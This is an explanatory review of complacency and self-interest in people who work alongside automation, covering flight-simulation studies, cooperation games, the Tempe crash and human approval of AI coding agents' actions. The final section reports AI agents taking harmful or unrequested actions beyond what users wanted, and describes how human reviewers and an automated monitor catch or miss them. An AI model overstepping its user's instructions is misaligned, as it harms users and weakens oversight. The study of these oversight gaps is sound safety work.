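# Complacency and Self-Interest in People Who Work with Autonomous Agents

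## What counts as complacency and what counts as self-interest

People increasingly share tasks with artificial agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own within a task. They include scripted bots that follow a few fixed rules and AI agents built on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. When a machine takes over part of the work, some people stop checking it, some put in less effort, and some keep for themselves what the joint task needs. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people operate equipment) have mostly examined the checking. Social psychologists and behavioural economists started from older questions about effort and cooperation among people, and researchers in each field use their own terms.

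Chiou (2016), in *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, built a task in which several of these behaviours can occur. A participant scheduled patients and staff in one simulated hospital while a program did the same for the hospital next door. Each hospital started an eight-minute trial with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, so filling all six rooms required borrowing the neighbour's nurses. One hospital was busy when the other was quiet, so lending was the obvious way to treat more patients overall.

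A participant in this task can lower the joint result by not reciprocating. The program lends her a surgeon when her hospital is busy, but she declines to lend one when its waiting room fills up. She can also not try, and leave patients waiting whom she would have treated if she had been running the hospital alone. Two small changes to the task would allow other failures. If the program also drew up the staffing plan for her own rooms and she only had to check it, she might not look. If the two hospitals funded a shared reserve of nurses from separate budgets, she might not contribute.

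Patients wait longer in all of these cases. The person who does not look usually gains little from the resulting error and would correct it if someone pointed it out, while the person who keeps the surgeon already knows where the surgeon is.

### Lapses of attention

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, and so missing failures or catching them late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) reviewed earlier definitions in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* and found broad agreement on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result.

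That last element causes trouble. Researchers have often measured complacency by counting the failures that people missed or noticed too slowly, and some have argued that nobody can infer complacency until an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues call this "somewhat circular" because the supposed effect has become part of the definition. An operator who checks as often as anyone reasonably could may still be unlucky and miss a failure that falls between two checks. Her colleague who never checks is complacent even if nothing fails on his shift and his record is spotless. The alternative is to compare how often a person monitors with how often it would be best to monitor, which depends on the failure rate, the harm a missed failure would cause, and the time and attention that checking takes.

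The comparison matters most for silent failures, which are errors that produce no warning. If the scheduling program assigns a doctor to a patient who needs a surgeon and no alarm sounds, the participant can catch the error only by checking the assignment.

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, including when the recommendation is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person acts on a mistaken flag or instruction. *Artificial intelligence, bias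 and clinical safety* describes automation bias in medicine, where a clinician accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence to confirm it, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

Complacency and bias differ mainly in the person's job. A complacent person was supposed to be watching a system, while a biased one was supposed to be making a decision and let the system's advice settle it. In practice the two are hard to separate, since a missed alarm can count as either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both, concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one.

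This is why both are called lapses of attention, though a lapse need not be laziness, since a complacent operator may be working hard on something else. Merritt and colleagues also note a view in the literature that shifting attention towards one's own manual work can be rational when the automation is very reliable. Whether the shift has gone too far depends on the norm for how much attention the automation should get.

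### Withheld effort and withheld resources

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. The research goes back to Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found in the late nineteenth century that people pulling a rope or a cart together each contributed less than people pulling alone. Poor coordination could explain that result, since a team that pulls at slightly different moments wastes force. *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) reviews later experiments that controlled for coordination and still found that people put in less effort in groups, in tasks including clapping, pumping air, solving mazes and watching for signals.

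Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. In Shepperd's account, it happens when a person thinks the group will succeed without her help. He discusses it alongside the sucker effect, in which a person holds back for fear that others will free ride on her. Kidwell and Bennett (1993), in *Employee Propensity to Withhold Effort*, argued that shirking, loafing and free riding all involve a propensity to withhold effort and differ mainly in the context or the reasons.

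Free riding is a choice, so it counts as self-interest. Social loafing is harder to classify because it is defined as making less effort in a group than alone, whatever the motive. Some people loaf because they have calculated that the others will manage without them, while others drift into it when nobody will notice their share of the result.

Self-regarding behaviour, the broadest of the terms for choices, means choosing what is best for oneself but worse for the partner or the joint result. Its opposite is cooperation, which Chiou defines as compromising one's own goals and interest for the sake of shared ones. Reciprocity falls between the two and means returning cooperation for cooperation and refusal for refusal. A person who reciprocates may look generous with one partner and selfish with another while following the same policy. In the hospital task, Chiou counted only returned cooperation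 as reciprocity. The program had to give first, and the participant then had to return something that left her own hospital worse off. A purely self-regarding participant would presumably keep what she had received.

Hoarding is a form of self-regarding behaviour in which a person keeps more of a shared resource than they currently need while a partner lacks it. Both conditions must hold. A hospital scheduler who is using all three of her nurses is not hoarding, even if a neighbouring hospital is desperately short of them. Leaving a nurse idle does no harm if the other hospital has nurses to spare.

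### Supervisor or partner

Which of these failures can happen depends a good deal on the person's position. A supervisor oversees a machine that does the work and steps in when it goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. A partner with equal authority works alongside the machine, and either can refuse the other's requests, as in the hospital task, where neither scheduler could overrule the other.

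Complacency is the typical failure of a supervisor, whose main duty is to watch. Chiou argues that working side by side avoids some of this problem because the person stays involved in the task. But equal partners can have conflicting goals. For example, a machine may request a nurse whom the person wants to keep. *Cooperation in Human-Agent Systems to Support Resilience*, the journal article on part of the same project, therefore presents the study of cooperation as a complement to the supervisory view, in which researchers have mostly studied how reliable a machine is and how much people rely on it.

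The name of a role can be misleading. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) told participants that they were in a team with an industrial robot, but gave them a supervisor's job. The participants inspected circuit boards that the robot had supposedly already checked for defects, marking defects it had missed and removing marks it had placed wrongly.

### What each tradition compares

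Human factors researchers judge whether someone is complacent by comparing how much the person monitored with an estimate of how much checking the situation required. They don't need a second person or a second condition for comparison.

Social psychologists test for loafing by comparing how people work in a team with how they work alone. Cymek and colleagues had one group inspect images of boards that a robot had already marked, while another group inspected the same images without marks or a partner. If the first group made less effort than the second, the difference would count as loafing.

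Behavioural economists compare how people treat machine and human partners. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. The definition refers to belief because the cleanest test keeps the partner's moves identical and changes only what the participant thinks is making them. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021) cites a review by March of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present.

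A person can meet some of these criteria and not others. An inspector might spend 20 seconds on each board when she works alone and 12 seconds when a robot has already checked it. She is loafing by definition. But if the robot misses so few defects that a longer second look isn't worthwhile, she is not complacent. And if she would also spend 12 seconds after an equally accurate human colleague, her behaviour is not specific to machines.

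### The payoffs of two games

Economists study free riding and self-regarding behaviour with games because both are easiest to identify when every choice has a known payoff. The games they use for this are social dilemmas, in which the choice that is best for each individual produces a bad result for the group if everyone makes it.

The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With illustrative numbers, and the person's payoff first in each cell:

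| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Person defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the person earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the person earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, but two players who both reason this way earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating. Other numbers would work, as long as a lone defector earns the most, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator. Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a partner that reciprocates can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round.

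The public goods game extends the problem to a larger group and to contributions of any size. Each player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier / group size) × total contributions

Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. The multiplier divided by the group size is 0.4, so each token that a player contributes returns 0.4 to its giver and 0.4 to each of the other three. The group as a whole gets back 1.6 tokens for one, while the giver loses 0.6. If everybody contributes everything, the fund holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Now let one player keep her 20 tokens while the others give all of theirs. The fund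 holds 60, grows to 96 and pays out 24 each, so the free rider ends with 44 and the three contributors with 24. (With two players who must give all or nothing, the same multiplier produces a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 36, 32, 20 and 16.)

Suppose a program that always contributes 20 tokens replaces one of the other players. A person still gains 0.6 by keeping a token, because in this game that gain does not depend on what anyone else does. Within a single round, then, the machine's presence gives her no financial reason to contribute less. If she does contribute less, the reason must be something else, such as what she expects of the program or whether she minds taking tokens from it. In the collective-risk game that Domingos and colleagues used, however, the group must reach a fixed total or probably lose what it has left, so other players' contributions can make one's own unnecessary.

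### One behaviour, several causes

An observer who sees a player contribute 10 of 20 tokens cannot tell from the number why she did it. Norbert Kerr's 1983 experiment, which Shepperd describes, shows how much work it takes to find out. Participants pumped air to reach a set target, either alone or with a partner. Those with a capable partner who worked hard pumped less than those working alone, apparently because they could rely on the partner to reach the target. Those with a capable partner who slacked also pumped less, apparently because they refused to do his share.

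So effort dropped in both partnerships, for opposite reasons. To test whether people were simply imitating a lazy partner, Kerr also had some people work for themselves next to a capable person who was making little effort. They pumped as hard as those who were alone, which ruled out imitation as the explanation for the sucker effect.

The same ambiguity arises when a machine is in the group. A player who gives 10 tokens may be free riding on a program that she expects to contribute regardless. Or she may expect the program to contribute little, and hold back to avoid being exploited. Domingos and colleagues found that people assumed the artificial agents in their groups would contribute less than the humans. She may also be reciprocating a low contribution in the previous round, or she may have misread the rules, in which case self-interest doesn't explain her choice. Evidence that the program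 always contributes in full should reassure a player who feared exploitation, but it should not lead a free rider to give more.

Refusals in the hospital task are just as hard to interpret. Chiou draws on a study of emergency departments by Stephens and colleagues, which distinguished defensive strategies from autonomous ones. A defensive unit secures staff for a rush that has not come yet, to the detriment of another unit. An autonomous unit keeps to itself because sharing does not seem worth the time and thought it takes to work out what the other unit needs. Under either strategy, the unit does not lend its surgeon. Participants were told only to treat as many patients as possible, and those who asked whether this included cooperating with the program were told that it was up to them. The feedback after each trial showed both hospitals' totals, but a participant could also refuse a request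 because she sincerely believed her job was to treat her own patients.

Sometimes the visible behaviour does not change. In an experiment by Cymek and colleagues, a robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of boards and missed five in the fourth. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the researchers detected no difference between the groups in the area searched, the time spent or the effort people reported. With 42 participants, they could have missed a modest difference in effort. They suspect that the people working after the robot searched as before but took in less of what they saw.

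That could be loafing, with inspectors putting in less mental effort, which timing them and recording their mouse movements would not detect. It could equally be complacency after three blocks in which the robot missed nothing. Cymek and colleagues suggest recording brain activity in future studies to measure mental effort, but a low reading could mean either that an inspector trusted the robot or that they had stopped trying.

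## Why people stop monitoring reliable automation

The inspectors who worked after the robot had watched it mark every defect through three blocks of boards before it missed any. Accounts of complacency usually begin with a record like that. Go back to the hospital scheduler, and suppose that a program now drafts her staffing plan each morning. For the first week she reads every line and finds nothing wrong. Each good plan makes her more confident about the next one, and each check that turns up nothing feels a little more like wasted time. Meanwhile patients arrive and phones ring, and if she neglects those she hears about it within minutes. So she starts to skim the plan, and after a month she only glances at it. Then one morning the program assigns a doctor to a patient who needs a surgeon. The plan looks like all the others, and she approves it. (People who approve an AI agent's actions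 one after another may fall into a habit in much the same way.)

This explanation depends on three claims: success makes operators more confident, confident operators shift their attention to other work, and they then miss a failure they would otherwise have caught. Any of these could be false even if the others are true. Tan and colleagues explain why operators are likely to miss the failure when a system gets worse without any outward sign. They have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors, some of them due to chance, while carrying on with the job.

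### The flight-simulation experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They ran two experiments, with 40 participants in total, on a flight simulation for a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), appears to describe the first experiment, which had 24 adult participants aged 19 to 43.

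Each participant had three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure meters. Software did most of the third job. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. When the software caught the shift, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed it, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.

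Half the participants used software whose reliability never changed. For some of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block, and for the others it caught nine, leaving the rest to the person. The remaining participants used software that switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, and the software caught no faults in the last 20 minutes of the final session.

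The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they differed in all eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the software's failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. People who did the same monitoring by hand caught over 70% of the faults, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. The 1993 paper found that constant reliability had made detection substantially worse by about 20 minutes. When the software stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never caught up.

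Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out three other explanations. Both groups had caught a similar, high share of faults when they monitored by hand. They also reacted equally fast, so the constant group wasn't trading accuracy for speed. And the two subgroups with constant software performed alike, so the variable group's advantage could not have come from having more failures to practise on.

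In the second experiment, people had only the meters to watch. They caught the software's failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable. So constant reliability is not enough by itself to make people miss things. They also need something else to do. (Performance this good does leave little room for reliability to make a difference, so a small effect could still be hiding there.)

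The level of reliability did not matter in the first experiment, which fits the scheduler's story badly. Software that caught nine of 16 faults left people with seven failures every ten minutes, a record that seems unlikely to lull anyone. The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's proposal that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it and keep that attitude if every later meeting looks the same. Software that misses seven faults in every block performs poorly but consistently. Other experiments have found that the level of reliability does matter. Merritt and colleagues cite one in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked by hand.

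The constant group's detection rate was low early on and stayed low, and the gap widened because the variable group improved. This is also awkward for the idea that complacency grows with each success, which predicts that the constant group would start well and slowly get worse. The instructions may be part of the reason people attended less to the meters from the start. The experimenters told everyone to focus on the other two tasks because the software would handle the meters, then added that the software was imperfect and that they had to supervise it. Both groups heard this, so it can't explain the difference between them.

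### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey built their 2010 review of complacency and automation bias around the contrast between the two experiments. On their account, people have limited attention to divide among competing tasks. A manual task needs constant input, since the target drifts off as soon as the participant lets go of the joystick. The automated task requires no action until it fails, and a silent failure gives no signal that action is needed. People therefore favour the manual tasks, especially when the automation has given them little reason to worry. When there are no manual tasks, as in the second experiment, they give the meters their full attention.

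The 1992 report also describes a separate experiment in which attention seems to move in this way. Software took over one of the three jobs for ten minutes at a time while participants did the other two. People kept the target closer to the centre when software was handling the meters or the fuel, and they reacted faster to the meters when it was handling the tracking or the fuel. However, they noticed less of what the software did. The researchers had built small oddities into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the target, and participants later reported noticing 50% of them in the tracking task, 40% in the monitoring task and 25% in the fuel task.

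If people with constant software in the complacency experiment had moved their attention from the meters to the joystick and the pumps, they should have shown a similar gain, tracking and managing fuel better than people with variable software. Parasuraman and colleagues found no such difference. An experiment with 24 participants could easily miss a small difference, but it is also possible that some of the attention people took off the meters did not go to anything else on the screen.

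Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. Merritt and colleagues describe studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the display that would have revealed them. Researchers tried at least twice to fix this by putting that part in the middle of the screen, where people can hardly avoid seeing it, but people still missed the failures.

The 2010 review explains this by noting that people can look at something without taking it in. Some participants in the studies it covers looked straight at information that contradicted the machine and followed the machine anyway. The review compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see an object in plain view because their attention is on something else. Cymek and colleagues suspected that something similar happened to their inspectors. This makes complacency harder to measure, because a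 record of where someone looked shows, at best, what they had a chance to notice.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from complacency. The review found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Gouraud and colleagues mention an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather with a professional crew at the controls. The crew had been concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly losing height.

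In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the work, so someone with very little to do has less attention available when a demand arrives. The second flight-simulation experiment is hard to reconcile with this theory, because its participants had the least to do of anyone and still caught failures very well. But they worked in short sessions, and the effects of having too little to do may take longer to appear.

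### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the problem of monitoring automation for long periods ten years before the flight-simulation experiments. Bainbridge wrote that engineers automate industrial processes largely because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. In her view, this may add to the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Operators keep only the work that the designers could not automate, including rare and difficult emergencies, and they get less practice for it than before.

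People are also poorly suited to monitoring. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge cites vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an automatic alarm, but someone must notice when the alarm stops working, and Bainbridge expected operators to neglect any system that had run acceptably for a long time. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a much later commentary, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle.

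Neglect also weakens the operator's response once they notice a failure. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no time to do this. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its own problem worse, to the training and procedures that human factors engineers rely on.

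When people's attention leaves a dull display, it often turns to their own thoughts. Psychologists call this mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates from different studies that people spend 24% to 60% of their time mind wandering. They also describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew a simulated approach to landing. The pilots' minds wandered more often when the automation did more and they had to interact with it less. They mostly used the spare time to think about other things rather than plan the rest of the flight.

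A year later, the same three researchers tested whether people daydream because they trust the machine, which would make daydreaming a form of complacency. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) asked 16 employees of a French aerospace laboratory to supervise an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles, for 50 minutes on each of two days. The autopilot chose the wrong side in five of 67 encounters on one day and in 27 on the other. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about where the participant's attention had been.

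| Ten-minute block | Reports of thoughts unrelated to the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 47% |

Participants trusted the less reliable autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered about equally often with both. Mind wandering increased over time, mostly after the first half hour. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect of reliability, but it gives no support to the idea that people's minds wander more when they trust the automation. When participants reported mind wandering, they also rated the work as less demanding, and their pupils had been narrower in the preceding seconds, which suggests that they had partly disengaged from the screen.

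This limits what the second flight-simulation experiment can show. People whose only task was to watch meters did well in 30-minute sessions, but a supervisor in a control room or a test car may watch for hours, and by then their own thoughts can compete for their attention.

### Learning how reliable a machine is

Some of the decline in checking comes from experience. People estimate how often the machine is right and check accordingly, so the accuracy of that estimate matters. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and then gave the probability that it would be right next time. The adviser's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it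 fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

The students' estimates moved towards the true rate but lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The adviser's most recent performance also had a large effect. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues considered, the delta rule, produces this kind of pattern with a simple update after every experience:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

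The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a person starts with an estimate of 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.1. Twenty correct answers in a row raise her estimate to 0.94. A single error lowers it to about 0.85, and nine more correct answers return it to 0.94. If she instead gave equal weight to every outcome she had seen, one error after 200 correct answers would lower her estimate by only half a percentage point. Recent events strongly influenced the students' answers, which is evidence against equal weighting. This influence also suggests that people will become wary after they notice an error, though perhaps only for a while.

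But the students always found out when the adviser was wrong, and someone supervising a machine often doesn't. In the flight simulation, if nobody caught a fault within ten seconds, the computer reset the pointer and the meter looked normal again. A participant who had been looking elsewhere had no way of knowing that anything had happened. If she counts every failure she misses as a success, the machine will seem more reliable to her than it is:

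apparent reliability = 1 − (share of failures caught × true failure rate)

If a machine fails 10% of the time, it appears to be right 92% of the time to a person who catches 80% of the failures. If she catches only 20%, it appears to be right 98% of the time. Being less vigilant therefore makes the machine look more reliable, which she can take as evidence that she doesn't need to be more vigilant. This could help explain why people with constant software never recovered in the flight simulation while the software was running, although the experiment did not test for it.

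### Differences between people

Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. For 25 years, researchers measured this with a scale that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed. Its items were mostly about how much people trusted particular machines, such as cash machines and medical scanners. Merritt and colleagues thought trust was a poor measure of complacency, because a busy person may stop monitoring a system she does not especially trust. They wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and gave them to 475 people recruited online.

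The items fell into two groups, one about using automation to ease one's workload and the other about monitoring it. The researchers then described various automated systems and asked respondents how often they would check each one. Only the monitoring items correlated significantly with the answers (r = −0.42), and they improved the prediction beyond the older scale and the other traits in the study, including a general propensity to trust machines.

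A correlation of that size accounts for about 18% of the variation. It may also overstate how well the scale predicts monitoring, because people described their attitude to monitoring and predicted how much they would monitor in the same survey. Merritt and colleagues recommend eye tracking as a stronger test. For now, the scale supports the view that trusting machines and failing to watch them are separate tendencies, but employers can't yet use it to decide who should not work in a control room.

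### When it makes sense to check less

All of this so far treats less checking as a failing. But checking takes time, and a person who checked everything would gain little from the machine. Whether a particular check is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the machine has failed, the chance *d* that a check would catch the failure, the loss *L* if the failure goes through, and the cost *c* of checking. A check is worth making when

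*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a check catches 80% of failures, that a missed failure costs 500 and that a check costs 2.

| | Machine fails 1 time in 100 | Machine fails 1 time in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss that a check prevents | 4 | 0.8 |
| Cost of the check | 2 | 2 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is one failure in 200. The better machine gets an average of two outputs wrong in every 1,000. Over 1,000 outputs, a person who never checks loses 1,000 on average, while a person who checks every time spends 2,000 on checking and loses another 200 to failures she misses. An investigator would find that the first person had let two failures through without looking, and might well call her complacent, although she lost less than she would have by checking every time.

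By the same rule, someone whose checks have become cursory can be worse off than someone who openly skips them. With the machine that fails once in 100 times, a check that still costs 2 but now catches only 30% of failures prevents an expected loss of just 1.5. Other people may also rely on the check even though it hardly works.

This defence of checking less has two weaknesses: the person may not know *p*, and *p* can change. If an update to the better machine made it fail once in 50 times, each check would be worth 8, but a person who had stopped checking would learn this only from the damage. Checking every twentieth output would cost an average of only 0.1 per output, but it would detect the change slowly. At the new failure rate, the machine would produce an average of about 1,250 outputs, about 25 of them wrong, before one of those checks caught a failure.

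The other problem is that *c* and *L* may fall on different people. Suppose the supervisor bears the whole cost of checking but only a tenth of the loss. For the machine that fails once in 100 times, a check is then worth 0.4 to her and costs her 2, so she skips it, although the group as a whole would be better off if she checked. She is complacent by the definition in terms of stakes, but her attention has not lapsed. She has worked out that skipping the check suits her, so a clearer display or a shorter shift would not change her decision. Aerossurance's *Complacency* discusses a conference paper in which Gemma Innes-Jones makes a related distinction between people who fail to perceive a risk and people who perceive it and decide to tolerate it.

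Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pressed the objection hardest. In a passage from 2000 that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the design of the system. They wanted researchers to judge complacency against the best possible rate of monitoring, which means first working out how often an ideal monitor would look at each part of the display. (Looking without seeing is a problem for this test too, because it counts looks.)

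*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made such a calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. The paper then applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. Their monitoring became more efficient over time, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor results, even though they looked complacent.

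That conclusion is fair against the version of complacency in the scheduler's story, where vigilance declines with each success. It is less convincing against the definition, under which people are complacent if they monitor less than the situation warrants. If reliability should have made no difference to how people monitored the automation, then the large gap in detection between Parasuraman and colleagues' two groups needs an explanation other than a sensible response to the odds. There is therefore good evidence that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant, but much weaker evidence that their monitoring declines gradually, at least over the two hours or so that these experiments lasted.

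### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a modified Volvo, with an automated driving system still in development, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

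The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, at 39 miles per hour. A car at that speed covers nearly 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is far more than it needs to stop. (How early an attentive driver would have seen someone crossing in the dark is a separate question.)

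The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. She had been driving for only about 19 minutes and had been looking at her personal phone throughout the trip, so this was not the gradual loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. Her inattention is also hard to justify under the rule for worthwhile checking. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars and a moment's attention has an 80% chance of preventing a death when the system fails, paying attention is worth eight dollars even if the chance of a fatal failure in that moment is only one in a million.

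It is harder to tell whether her behaviour was complacency or self-interest. Looking at a phone is a choice, and it benefited her but not the pedestrian. But she presumably did not expect to hit anyone, and she had no interest in doing so. She may have chosen to look away because she had come to believe that nothing would happen, but the finding does not establish what she believed.

The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticized Uber over "automation complacency." It listed the company's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The agency treated complacency as a foreseeable hazard that Uber should have planned for when it assigned one person to watch a car drive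 itself.

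## Approving and checking the work of AI agents

Software developers who use AI coding agents have a job much like the operator's in Uber's test car, except that the agent keeps stopping to ask questions. The developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer until it reports that the task is done. Before some of these actions, it shows a permission prompt, a short message with the proposed command, which the developer can allow or refuse. At the end, the developer looks at the finished code and decides whether to accept it.

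The developer approves single actions during the work and judges the result afterwards. Doing one well does not make up for neglecting the other. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, and a long series of harmless commands can produce code that miscalculates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about both tasks. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

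### Permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. When the agent instead presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

An approval rate alone can't show that anyone is careless. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of prompts, and a reviewer who never read them would approve 100%. The figure for plans is more informative because it shows that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But plans are also easier to disagree with, since a developer may reject one because she prefers a different approach, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

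To test whether people catch commands they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run.

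The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, and the remaining two numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the human reviewers and the automated check, they would have stopped 943 commands. The automated check alone stopped 937, so the human reviewers added only six.

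The testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the habit the scheduler fell into with her staffing plans. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read least to begin with. Most of the failure was also there early on, when the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. People with constant software in the flight simulation also did badly from early on.

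Anthropic published these results to justify its upcoming switch from asking most individual users about each action to using the automated check by default. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt. The 13.6% is therefore probably a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a dangerous command in their own projects, although the true rate would have to be much higher to match the automated check.

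Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favorable account of the automated check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The post says that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. But the check does better than people who hardly read the prompts, and many people in the experiment hardly read them.

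Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. These users were working on their own projects, but they had chosen how to supervise the agent, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

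### When people do refuse

People can do much better than the testers did. In an independent experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

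Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's actions. They refused 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it, and nearly all the participants in this group allowed it. They refused about 68% of the other six.

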